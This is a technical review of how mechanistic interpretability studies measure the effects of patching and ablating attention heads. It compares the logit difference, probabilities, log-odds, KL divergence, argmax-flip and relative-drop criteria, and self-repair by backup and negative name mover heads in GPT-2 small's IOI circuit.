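Much of the current preference for the logit difference goes back to Zhang and Nanda, who repeated the same patching experiments with different metrics. On IOI, they patched clean head outputs one at a time into the corrupted prompts described earlier. They detected both of GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, when they used the logit difference, but only 10.7 when they used the probability of the correct name.

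In the corrupted run, the model gives the original correct name an average probability of 0.03. Patching in a head can lower this average by at most 0.03, because a probability can't fall below zero. A logit has no such limit. The threshold for detection was −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean effect, so a head had to remove nearly all of the name's probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and missed the threshold.

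Zhang and Nanda then deliberately made the problem worse by replacing all three name mentions in the corrupted prompt with unrelated names, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Both negative heads were still detectable by logit difference, but neither was detectable by probability. When a corruption has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, measuring probability cannot reveal heads that lower it.

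This is a problem for denoising in particular, the only direction they tested. A noising experiment starts from the clean prompt, where the right name has a probability of about 0.48, so disabling a negative head can visibly raise it. Noising with probability as the metric avoids this floor but is still subject to the other distortions.

The choice of metric also changed where factual knowledge appeared to be located. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL five at a time, at every position. An influential earlier study that used probability had concluded that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times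 when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of a different landmark, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the last token had the larger total effect under the first metric and the middle tokens had the larger total effect under the second.

The factual experiment shows that the metrics give different results, but not which is right, because nobody has an independent list of the components that recall the fact. IOI has a reference list, but the negative name mover heads are on it because of their measured effect on the logit difference, so we should expect the same metric to find them again. The argument about the floor supports the logit difference more strongly, since it depends only on the fact that probabilities cannot go below zero.

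### When damage looks like recovery

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other metric when metrics disagree, but they note that it is especially prone to one kind of false positive. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely disrupts the model will make its predictions more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference.

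The earlier patching example, where the gap was 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, shows how large this error can be. A patch that damaged the model so that it scored every name the same would bring the gap to 0, and the usual formula would give (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.5. The component would appear to have restored half of the behaviour, even though the model could no longer tell the two names apart. Log probability and probability don't count damage as recovery in this way, because they rise only when the right answer itself becomes more probable.

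To address this, they recommend looking at the two logits or log probabilities separately as well as at the difference between them. They also recommend calculating several metrics every time, since this takes very little computation once the model has run.

### What the other measures register

The table applies the common alternatives to the three-token example. The first row is the starting point. The second lowers the logits of both names by 2.5, the third raises the "Mary" logit by 1, and the fourth lowers the "John" logit by 1. The numbers assume a vocabulary of just these three tokens, and all logarithms are natural.

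| Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | Logit difference | p("Mary") | log p("Mary") | Log-odds of "Mary" | KL divergence from first row | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 8 | 3 | 84% | −0.17 | 1.69 | 0 | "Mary" |
| 7.5, 4.5, 8 | 3 | 37% | −0.99 | −0.53 | 0.54 | "the" |
| 11, 7, 8 | 4 | 94% | −0.07 | 2.69 | 0.05 | "Mary" |
| 10, 6, 8 | 4 | 87% | −0.14 | 1.87 | 0.02 | "Mary" |

Only the change in the second row alters the output, and every measure except the logit difference reflects it. The logit difference rises by the same amount in the last two rows, while the other measures distinguish a real gain for "Mary" from the loss of a weak competitor.

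**A single logit** is the simplest choice. The logit of "Mary" falls from 10 to 7.5 in the second row, so it reflects that change. But it would also fall if every logit in the vocabulary dropped by 2.5, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda find that a single logit tends to work in practice, particularly if the software first shifts the logits so that their mean is zero. It can still mislead when a component contributes to many logits at once.

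**Probability** depends on every token's logit, so it reflects the model's output more closely than the logit difference does, but it is unevenly sensitive to changes in logits. If a component raises one token's logit by a small amount δ without changing the others, that token's probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. This increase is largest when p is 50% and almost zero when p is near 0% or 100%.

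**Log probability** rises by about (1 − p)δ under the same change. This fixes the problem at the low end, because changes to a rare token's logit register in full. Log probability still saturates at the high end, where further increases in the logit of a clear favourite barely change it. It also cannot distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes all names, or a rise in the right answer's logit from a fall in the logits of its strongest rivals.

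A token's **log-odds** are the logarithm of its odds against all other tokens combined, p / (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used them to measure suppression in the Llama-2 chat models. The researchers told the models to complete a factual statement without using a certain word. The odds of a model giving the correct answer were on average over 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than when an incorrect word was.

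Effects of this size call for a scale that works at both extremes. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability changes by less than one percentage point and the log probability by about 0.01, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 to produce the change. Log-odds rise by exactly 9.22. The paper proves this in general: adding c to one logit, with the others fixed, adds c to that token's log-odds. Written out in logits, the reason is plain:

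log-odds("Mary") = logit("Mary") − log Σ e^logit(t), summed over every token t except "Mary"

A token's log-odds are also a logit difference, but they compare the token with the rest of the vocabulary combined. Chlenski and colleagues use "log-odds" differently, to mean the logit difference between two tokens. If a token's log-odds are positive, it has more than half of the probability and greedy decoding must output it, but a token with negative log-odds may still rank first.

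Log-odds lose much of what makes the two-token gap useful. The head that promotes all names would again affect the measurement. The pooled term is also not linear in the components' outputs, so their contributions no longer add up exactly. Wang, Wang and their co-authors patched the 1,057 components of the 7-billion-parameter model from prompts that forbade the right answer into prompts that did not. The sum of the components' individual effects was close to their joint effect for small sets, but smaller than the joint effect for larger ones.

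KL divergence, which McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7, covers the whole distribution but gives more weight to changes among probable tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows this for small interventions, where the divergence is roughly half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a divergence of about ε²/2. The same changes to two very improbable tokens give a divergence of almost zero, even though the logit difference changes by 2ε in both cases. We therefore learn little about the distribution from a change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unless the names already held a good share of the probability.

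KL divergence has no sign, which some researchers consider its main advantage. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) removes connections from a model step by step to find the subnetwork, or circuit, that performs a task. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads can have a larger logit difference than the full model, and so appear better even though it is incomplete. KL divergence treats any departure from the full model's output as an error, whether the logit difference rises or falls. Heimersheim and Nanda call it a good metric for comparing full outputs, but note that it also picks up much variation unrelated to the task.

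KL divergence can also miss the negative heads that this report is about. Zhang and Nanda also tried a corruption that replaced the first mention of each name and kept the second mention of the subject. With the logit difference they found all three name mover heads and both negative heads, while with KL divergence they found the three name movers but missed both negative heads. They warn of this problem only for probability, but their result counts against KL divergence too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) raises a similar concern about a task in which the model names the category of a thing. An automatic search guided by KL divergence found a circuit that fully reproduced the model's performance but may have omitted important heads that work against the right answer.

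A KL-based score can also become unstable when a model is very confident. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, reports this problem after reinforcement learning had made the answers nearly deterministic. Large values could then come partly from comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

### What later studies kept and changed

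The logit difference is still the default. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, adopts it, citing Zhang and Nanda's evidence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference between clean and corrupted inputs the canonical measure of signal strength for IOI-style work. It scores only the first token of multi-token answers, such as some country names, as the original tasks did. This misses cases where the first token is right but the completed answer is wrong, a problem IOI avoids by using single-token names.

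Other studies keep the subtraction but apply it to different quantities. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model expects a living or a non-living thing next. Because no single pair of words can represent these categories, it subtracts the average logit of a set of inanimate words from that of a set of animate ones. The paper considered using only the highest-scoring words in each set, since the many implausible ones might dilute the signal. It also tried probabilities, which compressed the differences into a narrow range. It settled on the full average because this was stable across models.

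*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original choice among ten confidence levels with the mean logit of the other nine. This average includes more competitors than the classic logit difference, but it can hide a competitor with a higher logit. If the right option has a logit of 5 and the three wrong ones have 6, 0 and 0, the right option is 3 above the average of the others, even though one wrong option has a higher logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer with the mean of four options, but avoids this problem by also checking whether the right answer has the highest logit of the four.

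Some researchers now report a second measure that covers the rest of the vocabulary. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. They use logits to find components that demote an option, and probabilities to check whether a change is specific to the answer letters or affects the whole vocabulary. Their plots of scores across layers include a line for the highest-scoring token outside the answer options. When the best of the four letters rises above that line, it has become the model's top prediction.

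Xu recommends reporting both the logit difference and the share of prompts on which the right name is the argmax token. In one of Xu's experiments, mean-ablating five heads in OLMoE that attend to the repeated name cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, but the share stayed at about 59%. Xu concludes that these heads control the margin between the names and that other heads determine the argmax token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also reports the proportion of trials in which the argmax token changes alongside its logit difference.

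## How do argmax-flip and relative-drop criteria work, and where does each fail?

To decide whether intervening on a head had an effect, researchers can check whether the model's top token changed (an argmax-flip criterion) or calculate what share of the logit difference the intervention removed (a relative-drop criterion). The two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions on the same prompt.

### Defining a flip

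Write z(t) for the logit of token t before the intervention and z′(t) for its logit afterwards. The broadest definition counts any change of the argmax token:

any flip: argmax z′(t) ≠ argmax z(t), over every token t in the vocabulary

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which an intervention changes the model's top token. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) plots this rate for interventions on neurons in each layer. The rate was highest in the final layers of every model.

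This definition treats all changes alike. If a researcher ablates a head that copies "Mary", a flip to "John" counts the same as a flip to "the" or to a nonsense token. A stricter definition names the new token in advance:

flip to a predicted target: argmax z(t) ≠ target and argmax z′(t) = target, over every token t in the vocabulary

General damage to the model is less likely to satisfy this, because damage has no particular tendency to put the predicted token first.

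Some studies compare only a list of candidates, C, and ignore all other tokens:

change of winner: argmax z′(t) ≠ argmax z(t), over the tokens t in C

If C contains only "Mary" and "John", the winner changes exactly when the logit difference changes sign. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* uses this kind of criterion on multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly under one persona and wrongly under another. A change of winner among the four answer options does not show that the model would output any of them.

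### Defining a relative drop

With LD for the logit difference, the formula is

relative drop = (LD_before − LD_after) / LD_before

If LD_before is positive, a drop of 0% means the gap did not change, 100% means the two names are tied, and more than 100% means the wrong name leads. A negative drop means the gap has grown.

The table applies both criteria to a prompt with starting logits of 10 for "Mary", 7 for "John" and 8 for "the". All the numbers are invented, and every other token has a negligible logit.

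| Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | Logit difference | Relative drop | Higher of the two names | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 8 (before) | 3 | – | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| 8.5, 7, 8 | 1.5 | 50% | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| 7.9, 4.9, 8 | 3 | 0% | "Mary" | "the" |
| 6.9, 7, 8 | −0.1 | 103% | "John" | "the" |
| 7, 8.5, 8 | −1.5 | 150% | "John" | "John" |

Lowering "Mary" to 8.5 causes a large relative drop but doesn't flip the top token. Lowering both names by 2.1 flips the top token, though the logit difference between the names stays the same. Lowering "Mary" to 6.9 puts it below "John", so the relative drop exceeds 100%, but the model doesn't output "John". If "John" is the predicted target, only the last intervention meets every definition of a flip.

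### A flip needs a shift larger than the lead

Let m be the top token before the intervention, and let Δ(t) = z′(t) − z(t) be the change in a token's logit. A rival v overtakes m if

z(v) + Δ(v) > z(m) + Δ(m)

which rearranges to

Δ(v) − Δ(m) > z(m) − z(v)

The left side is the amount that v gains on m, and the right side is m's original lead over v. Leaving ties aside, the top token changes if and only if at least one rival gains more on m than it trailed by, as Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The lead over the strongest rival is the smallest of these leads, so no flip can occur unless some token gains more than that lead.

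In the example, "Mary" leads "the" by 2 and "John" by 3. Lowering "Mary" by 1.5 leaves it ahead of both. Lowering both names by 2.1 puts "the" just ahead of "Mary", while "John" stays 3 behind "Mary". Raising "John" alone by 2.5 would still leave it 0.5 behind "Mary", even though 2.5 exceeds the lead of "Mary" over "the". The condition also implies that the top token keeps its place if every logit moves by less than half its lead over the strongest rival.

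A flip rate therefore depends on both the size of an effect and how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the right name's logit by exactly 1 on every prompt and changes nothing else. The output flips on exactly the prompts where the right name led the runner-up by less than 1. If the lead is that small on 50% of one model's prompts and 5% of another's, the flip rates are 50% and 5%, even though ablating the head has the same effect on the logits in both models.

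*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the relation for small random disturbances. If the changes in the logits are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) · σ / √π

where ρ(0) is the density of near-ties, meaning how many predictions per unit of lead have a lead close to zero. With σ = 0.1 and a density of 0.2, about 1.1% of predictions flip. Doubling either quantity doubles the rate, so the rate alone can't show which of them is responsible for a difference between two models. Ablating a head shifts logits systematically, so this formula does not predict its flip rate, but the dependence on the model's leads remains.

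Studies of rounding error show how much the top logit's lead over the second matters. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. With greedy decoding, 59 outputs diverged. In 30 of those, the top two logits were exactly tied at the step where the outputs first differed. When the outputs agreed, the median lead was several logits. The accumulated rounding error inside the model was about the same size in both groups.

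*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested whether a small Qwen model makes the same predictions when it processes a text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 predictions, 62 flipped. All 62 had leads in the lowest range, which held 4.3% of the predictions, and none had a lead above 0.05. The study also ran every text alone twice and found no flips, so variation between identical runs did not cause the 62. Studies that count flips after an ablation need the same check, because changing the batch size or number format can flip near-ties even when no head has changed.

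The flip rate may stop tracking the size of a disturbance when the disturbance is large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that disagreed with its uncompressed version on about 40% of tokens when its attention cache was in a low-precision format, and on 42.8% when its weights were. To explain the similarity, the paper hypothesizes that the top token in maths and code often leads by only 1 to 3 logits, and that a disturbance at least that large flips roughly half of the contested tokens, whatever its source. If this is right, two interventions with quite different effects on the logits could have almost the same flip rate.

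The opposite problem arises when a model is very confident. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that when accuracy is almost perfect, a model may lose substantial confidence without any of its top tokens changing. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* splits the flip rate by the top token's original lead, which makes both problems visible.

### When percentages mislead

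The relative drop also depends on the model's starting confidence, because it divides by the starting logit difference. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by the same 0.5 on two prompts, the drop is 10% on a prompt that started at 5 and 500% on one that started at 0.1.

The relative drop has the wrong sign when the original logit difference is negative. Suppose the model already gives the wrong name the higher logit, with a logit difference of −0.5, and an ablation lowers this to −1. The ablation has made the model worse, but the relative drop is (−0.5 + 1) / −0.5 = −100%, which looks like an improvement.

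These prompts affect an average differently depending on the order of calculation. Researchers can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average:

ratio of means = [mean(LD_before) − mean(LD_after)] / mean(LD_before)

mean of ratios = mean[(LD_before − LD_after) / LD_before]

If the logit difference falls from 6 to 3 on one prompt (a 50% drop) and from 0.1 to −0.4 on another (a 500% drop), the mean of ratios is 275%, but the ratio of means is only 57%. The ratio of means is an average of the individual percentage drops, weighted by each prompt's starting logit difference. It is more stable because prompts that start near zero hardly count, but this also means it mainly describes the prompts on which the model strongly preferred the right name.

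Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the best-known result on IOI depends on whether one averages before or after calculating the percentage. Wang and colleagues had tested their proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the share of the logit difference that remained, which is 100% minus the relative drop. They averaged the logit differences first and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues calculated the share on each prompt before averaging and got substantially higher percentages. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

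The more stable calculation can hide large differences between prompts. In the same experiments, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matched the model well on average did not match it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend examining the worst cases as well as the average.

Both orders are in use. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, calculates the share on each prompt and then averages the shares. It adds connections to a circuit, 20 at a time, until this average lies between 99% and 101%. The average can fall within this narrow range even when individual prompts are far outside it, since two prompts with shares of 50% and 150% also average 100%.

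Values below 0% or above 100% can be valid. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios instead of raising them to zero, because a negative sign shows that an intervention pushed the score below its corrupted baseline. Researchers could avoid extreme ratios by leaving out prompts with a small starting gap, but the result would then apply only to prompts on which the model was already fairly confident. Reporting the drop in logits next to the percentage avoids this restriction.

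### Two criteria applied to the same patches

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a relative drop and a flip measure on the same IOI experiments in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store". Both sentences continue with John giving something away, so the right answer is "Mary" in both. A patch that carries the wrong information about position should therefore make the model favour "John".

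Most of their patches changed an activation along only one direction. They found one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer by searching for the largest effect on the logit difference. A third direction, also in the residual stream, is the one that most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. They also split each direction into a null-space part, which a later weight matrix maps to zero, and the remaining row-space part.

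Their fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the relative drop, calculated on each prompt and then averaged. Their interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the repeated name, here "John".

| What the patch replaced | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
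| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Name mover attention direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its row-space part | 106.47% | 40.6% |
| Its null-space part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The two measures rank the patches in the same order, except that four of them tie or nearly tie at the bottom on interchange accuracy. However, they differ greatly on how much a patch achieved. Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference but makes the model predict the wrong name in only about one run in 24. A 100% drop in the logit difference only brings the two names to a tie, and a patch that turned an average logit difference of 3.5 into −3.5 would score 200%.

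Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components often contribute to the same prediction, which is the usual argument for continuous metrics. They consider a component significant if it consistently shifts the logit difference by 50%, even if the prediction never changes, and argue that three such components together would robustly change it. This is a persuasive reason not to discard the component, but they assume that the three effects add up and that later layers do not compensate. Also, a combined drop of 150% would put "John" ahead of "Mary", but not necessarily ahead of every other token.

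They also write that an FLDD above 100% means the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name "more often than not". This doesn't hold for predictions in their own table, where the name mover attention direction has an FLDD of 111.5% but an interchange accuracy of 45.1%. A few prompts with very large drops can pull the average above 100% while most prompts stay below it. Also, if interchange accuracy requires the wrong name to beat the whole vocabulary, some runs may have ended in a third token.

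The MLP direction also shows the limits of both criteria. Makelov and colleagues present it as an illusion. Patching the whole MLP activation does not make the model favour the wrong name, and they conclude that patching the single direction works by activating a normally dormant pathway. The 46.7% drop is a real effect of the patch, but it is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction to track the order of the names, and a high flip rate would not have settled this either.

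### Margins and changed tokens in stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives both measures for a different task. Gemma 3 27B reads a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then states its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The logit difference here is the version that compares the original choice with the mean of the other nine. The first-token change rate is

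change rate = number of trials on which the top confidence token changes / number of trials

As written, the formula compares only the ten confidence tokens, so it measures whether the highest-scoring token among those ten changes. However, the researchers confirmed that the model's top token matched the generated text and belonged to a valid phrase.

The measures agree when the intervention is severe. When the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, the logit difference on high-confidence trials fell to near zero, the first token changed in 100% of trials, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. If the logit of the original choice equals the average of the other nine, at least one of those nine must be at least as high. A 100% drop in this version of the logit difference therefore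 means that the original choice has lost first place or tied for it, which is not true of a gap between two names.

The measures give different results when the intervention is milder. In further experiments, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt that asks for a confidence digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Blocked attention | First-token change rate |
|---|---|---|
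| Digit | From the last position to a control position | about 10% |
| Digit | From the last position to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Digit | From the last position to the line break after the answer | about 21% at its peak |
| Digit | From that line break to the answer | about 20% at its peak |
| Phrase | From all later positions to the line break | 20% |
| Phrase | From all later positions to the last answer token | 50% |
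| Phrase | From all later positions to the whole answer | 70% |

Blocking the path from the last position to the line break markedly reduced the logit difference, but even at the peak about 79% of trials kept the same first token. A researcher who measured only the logit difference could report a clear effect on confidence without realising that most stated confidence levels had not changed. The path under study does not explain all of the 21% of trials where the first token did change. Blocking an irrelevant position changes about 10% of the tokens, so the excess is about 11 percentage points.

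The change rate also gives every change the same weight, so moving from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" counts as much as moving to "No chance". The study therefore reports a third measure, the change in confidence, using the midpoint of each phrase's probability range. By that measure, the move to "Highly likely" is a fall of 0.1 and the move to "No chance" is a fall of 0.9.

### Sampling and longer answers

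Under greedy decoding, the next token changes exactly when the argmax flips. If the software samples from the probabilities instead, an intervention can change many outputs without a flip. In the first example, lowering the logit of "Mary" from 10 to 8.5 reduces its probability from 84% to 55%. "Mary" is still the argmax token, but sampling now produces a different token 45% of the time.

Total variation distance is a suitable measure. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities, and it equals the smallest possible share of draws on which the two versions of the model would output different tokens. For the change above, it is 30%. An intervention that moves the logits from 8.1, 5.1 and 8 to 7.9, 4.9 and 8 flips the argmax token from "Mary" to "the", but its total variation distance is only 5%.

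When an answer has several tokens, a flip of the first token is neither necessary nor sufficient for a different answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the model writes one digit at a time. A change from 95 to 9 would leave the first digit unchanged, while a change from 89 to 90 would flip it. For this prompt, the researchers tracked both the first digit and the complete number. Later digits need to be examined separately because each depends on the intervention and on the digits already written.

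Du and colleagues ran a larger test, though they changed the number format rather than a head. Of the 59 maths answers that diverged in TinyLlama, only 4 differed at the first token, so a first-token criterion would have missed the other 55. Some of the 59 divergences did not affect the result, since 58 of the 100 outputs had the same final number but only 41 matched token for token.

The gap was much wider on programming problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical code in the two formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the results of running the code agreed for 97.6%. So whether an output counts as changed depends on whether researchers compare tokens, final answers or the results of running code.

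Researchers also have to compare answers prompt by prompt, because many can change between right and wrong while the overall score barely moves. On 100 maths problems, the same Qwen model answered 27% correctly in one format and 28% in the other. It solved nine problems only in the first format and ten only in the second, so correctness changed on 19% of the prompts.

### What the two criteria establish together

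If an ablation causes a large relative drop in the logit difference on a prompt and changes the argmax token to the name the researcher predicted, it has weakened the model's preference between the names and changed the next token under greedy decoding. A large drop without a flip shows only that the logit difference fell. If the argmax token flips without a drop, the ablation has changed something other than the model's preference between the names, such as its tendency to output a name at all.

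The large relative drop and the argmax flip have to occur on the same prompts. An ablation could produce an average drop of 50% and a flip rate of 20% by greatly weakening the preference on confident prompts without flipping any of them, while slightly disturbing some near-ties and changing their output. Counting the prompts that meet both criteria rules this out.

When researchers choose between two circuits, the one with the better score may reproduce the model's behaviour less well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits in pairs and found such reversals with KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probability, so replacing one score with another did not remove the problem.

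Any threshold for a large drop, such as 50%, is a choice, because no fixed percentage marks the point at which the output changes. In the first example, if only the logit of "Mary" falls, the output flips once the relative drop exceeds 67%. If "the" had started at 9.5 instead of 8, a drop of just over 17% would have flipped it. If "the" had started at 5, the output would not have changed until "John" overtook "Mary" at 100%. A rule that a head matters if it flips, say, 10% of prompts is also a choice, because the share depends on how many near-ties the prompts contain. Researchers can fix a threshold before running the experiment and report how the count changes at other values, but readers still need the original leads to interpret the count.

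## Why can a head's own contribution differ from the effect of removing it?

A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit difference. Its total effect is the change in the logit difference when researchers ablate the head and let every later layer recompute. The two often disagree, because later layers read the residual stream and write something different once the head's output is missing. Researchers call this self-repair when the later layers make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by subtraction:

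self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same subtraction works for a logit difference. For a head that normally lowers the score, self-repair is negative, because ablating the head raises the score by less than the head had lowered it. If removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, later components perform worse without it, which they call downstream breakage.

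### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The three they knew of had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference, so ablating all three should have ruined the model's performance on IOI, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They repeated their search for direct effects with the name movers ablated, and found heads that now promoted "Mary" but had not stood out before. They named the eight strongest backup name mover heads. In the intact model, these eight heads behave in different ways. Four act much like weaker name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

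Their measure of direct effect is slightly broader than direct logit attribution. It blocks a head's influence on other attention heads but still includes the changes the head causes in later MLPs' outputs. Rushing and Nanda count only what the head itself writes as its direct effect, so they classify those MLP changes as self-repair.

Backup heads also make it harder to tell whether a proposed circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, and the full circuit's was 0.46 away. By that test the simpler circuit looks better, but it breaks down without its name movers and the real model does not. They therefore also tested completeness:

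incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the whole model and K a set of heads removed from both. The full circuit did well when K was random or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst K found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model has more redundancy than the eight backup heads account for.

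### Repair by suppressing less

Copy suppression is one explanation for the small drop, since a suppression head suppresses a token less when earlier components no longer promote it. On the Mary and John task, this happens in three steps.

1. In the intact model, the name movers promote "Mary". The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" in response and lower her logit.
2. Researchers ablate the name movers, and "Mary" loses the logit they were adding.
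3. The negative heads now find a weaker prediction of "Mary", attend to her less and take less away.

Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, but the negative heads subtract only 0.5 when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers then lowers the logit difference by 1.5 instead of 3, although no other head has started to copy "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the repair each later component accounts for. They recorded each component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y), and defined

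share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summed over every component i after the name movers

If a negative head's contribution rises from −2 to −1, a backup head's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and all other components together gain 0.2, the total gain is 2 and the negative head accounts for 50% of it. In the real experiment, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the total gain.

The 39% is copy suppression's share of the changes in later heads and MLPs, not the fraction of the lost logit difference that it restored. These shares add up to 100%, but a component that lowers the logit difference further has a negative share, so the others add up to more than 100%. It is also unclear which heads the experiment removed. The text describes an ablation of all three name movers, but the figure's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the third name mover, L10H0, appears in the figure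 among the heads that respond.

The claim that the 39% is almost entirely copy suppression rests on a separate test. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences with three unrelated names. L10H7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and L11H10 gave it 0.0006 more. This is strong evidence that the name movers cause the negative heads to attend more to "Mary".

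If a negative head attends equally to both names after the ablation, the logit difference can make the repair look more complete than it is. Suppose the head lowers "Mary" by 2 in the intact model, and lowers "Mary" and "John" by 1 each after the ablation. Its contribution to the logit difference goes from −2 to 0, but "Mary" gains only 1 relative to other tokens such as "the". The logit difference would overstate that gain by a factor of two.

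### Repair by copying more

Backup heads also raise the logit difference after the ablation, but they do it by copying a name that they previously attended to less.

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the name movers on their attention to "Mary" | Increases it | Reduces it |
| Effect of their attention on the logit of "Mary" | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Response to ablation of the name movers | Less suppression | More copying |

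McDougall and colleagues found support for this contrast in the weights. For each of 141 names, they calculated what a name mover writes when it copies that name, and how strongly this output would draw a later head's attention to each name in the list. They then ranked the copied name against the other 140. The median rank was 1 for both negative heads, so the copied name would typically draw their attention more than any other name. For L11H2, a backup head, the median rank was 141, the lowest possible. The results were the same for every name mover they paired with these heads.

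The weights do not fully explain what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the signal that reaches these heads' attention and removed the unembedding direction of "Mary", which a name mover writes along when it promotes that name. Most of the backup heads still contributed about as much to the logit difference as before, so some other part of the name movers' output must control them. Even for L10H7, the rest of the output mattered slightly more than the unembedding direction in deciding between the two names. It is well established that the name movers control both kinds of head, but not which information in their output does so.

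### The negative heads stand in for each other

L10H7 and L11H10 suppress the same predictions, and L11H10 comes one layer later. Ablating L10H7 leaves a prediction stronger when it reaches L11H10, so L11H10 suppresses it more. If each head normally subtracts 1 from the logit difference, removing L10H7 might raise it by only 0.6, because L11H10 would then subtract 1.4 (these numbers are again invented).

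McDougall and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by ablating separate routes from L10H7 to the output. Cutting the direct route raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, while cutting all the routes through later components raised it by 0.0016. When they cut the indirect routes but left the connection to L11H10 intact, the loss rose by 0.0008. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on loss therefore runs through L11H10, the other negative head. The KL divergence hardly differed between the two indirect cuts, which they found surprising and did not explain.

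In IOI, the negative heads clearly reduce the logit difference but normally leave the output unchanged. McDougall and colleagues write that the heads suppress the right name, "but not enough to change the model's prediction". In the preprint they had written "top prediction", which is clearer.

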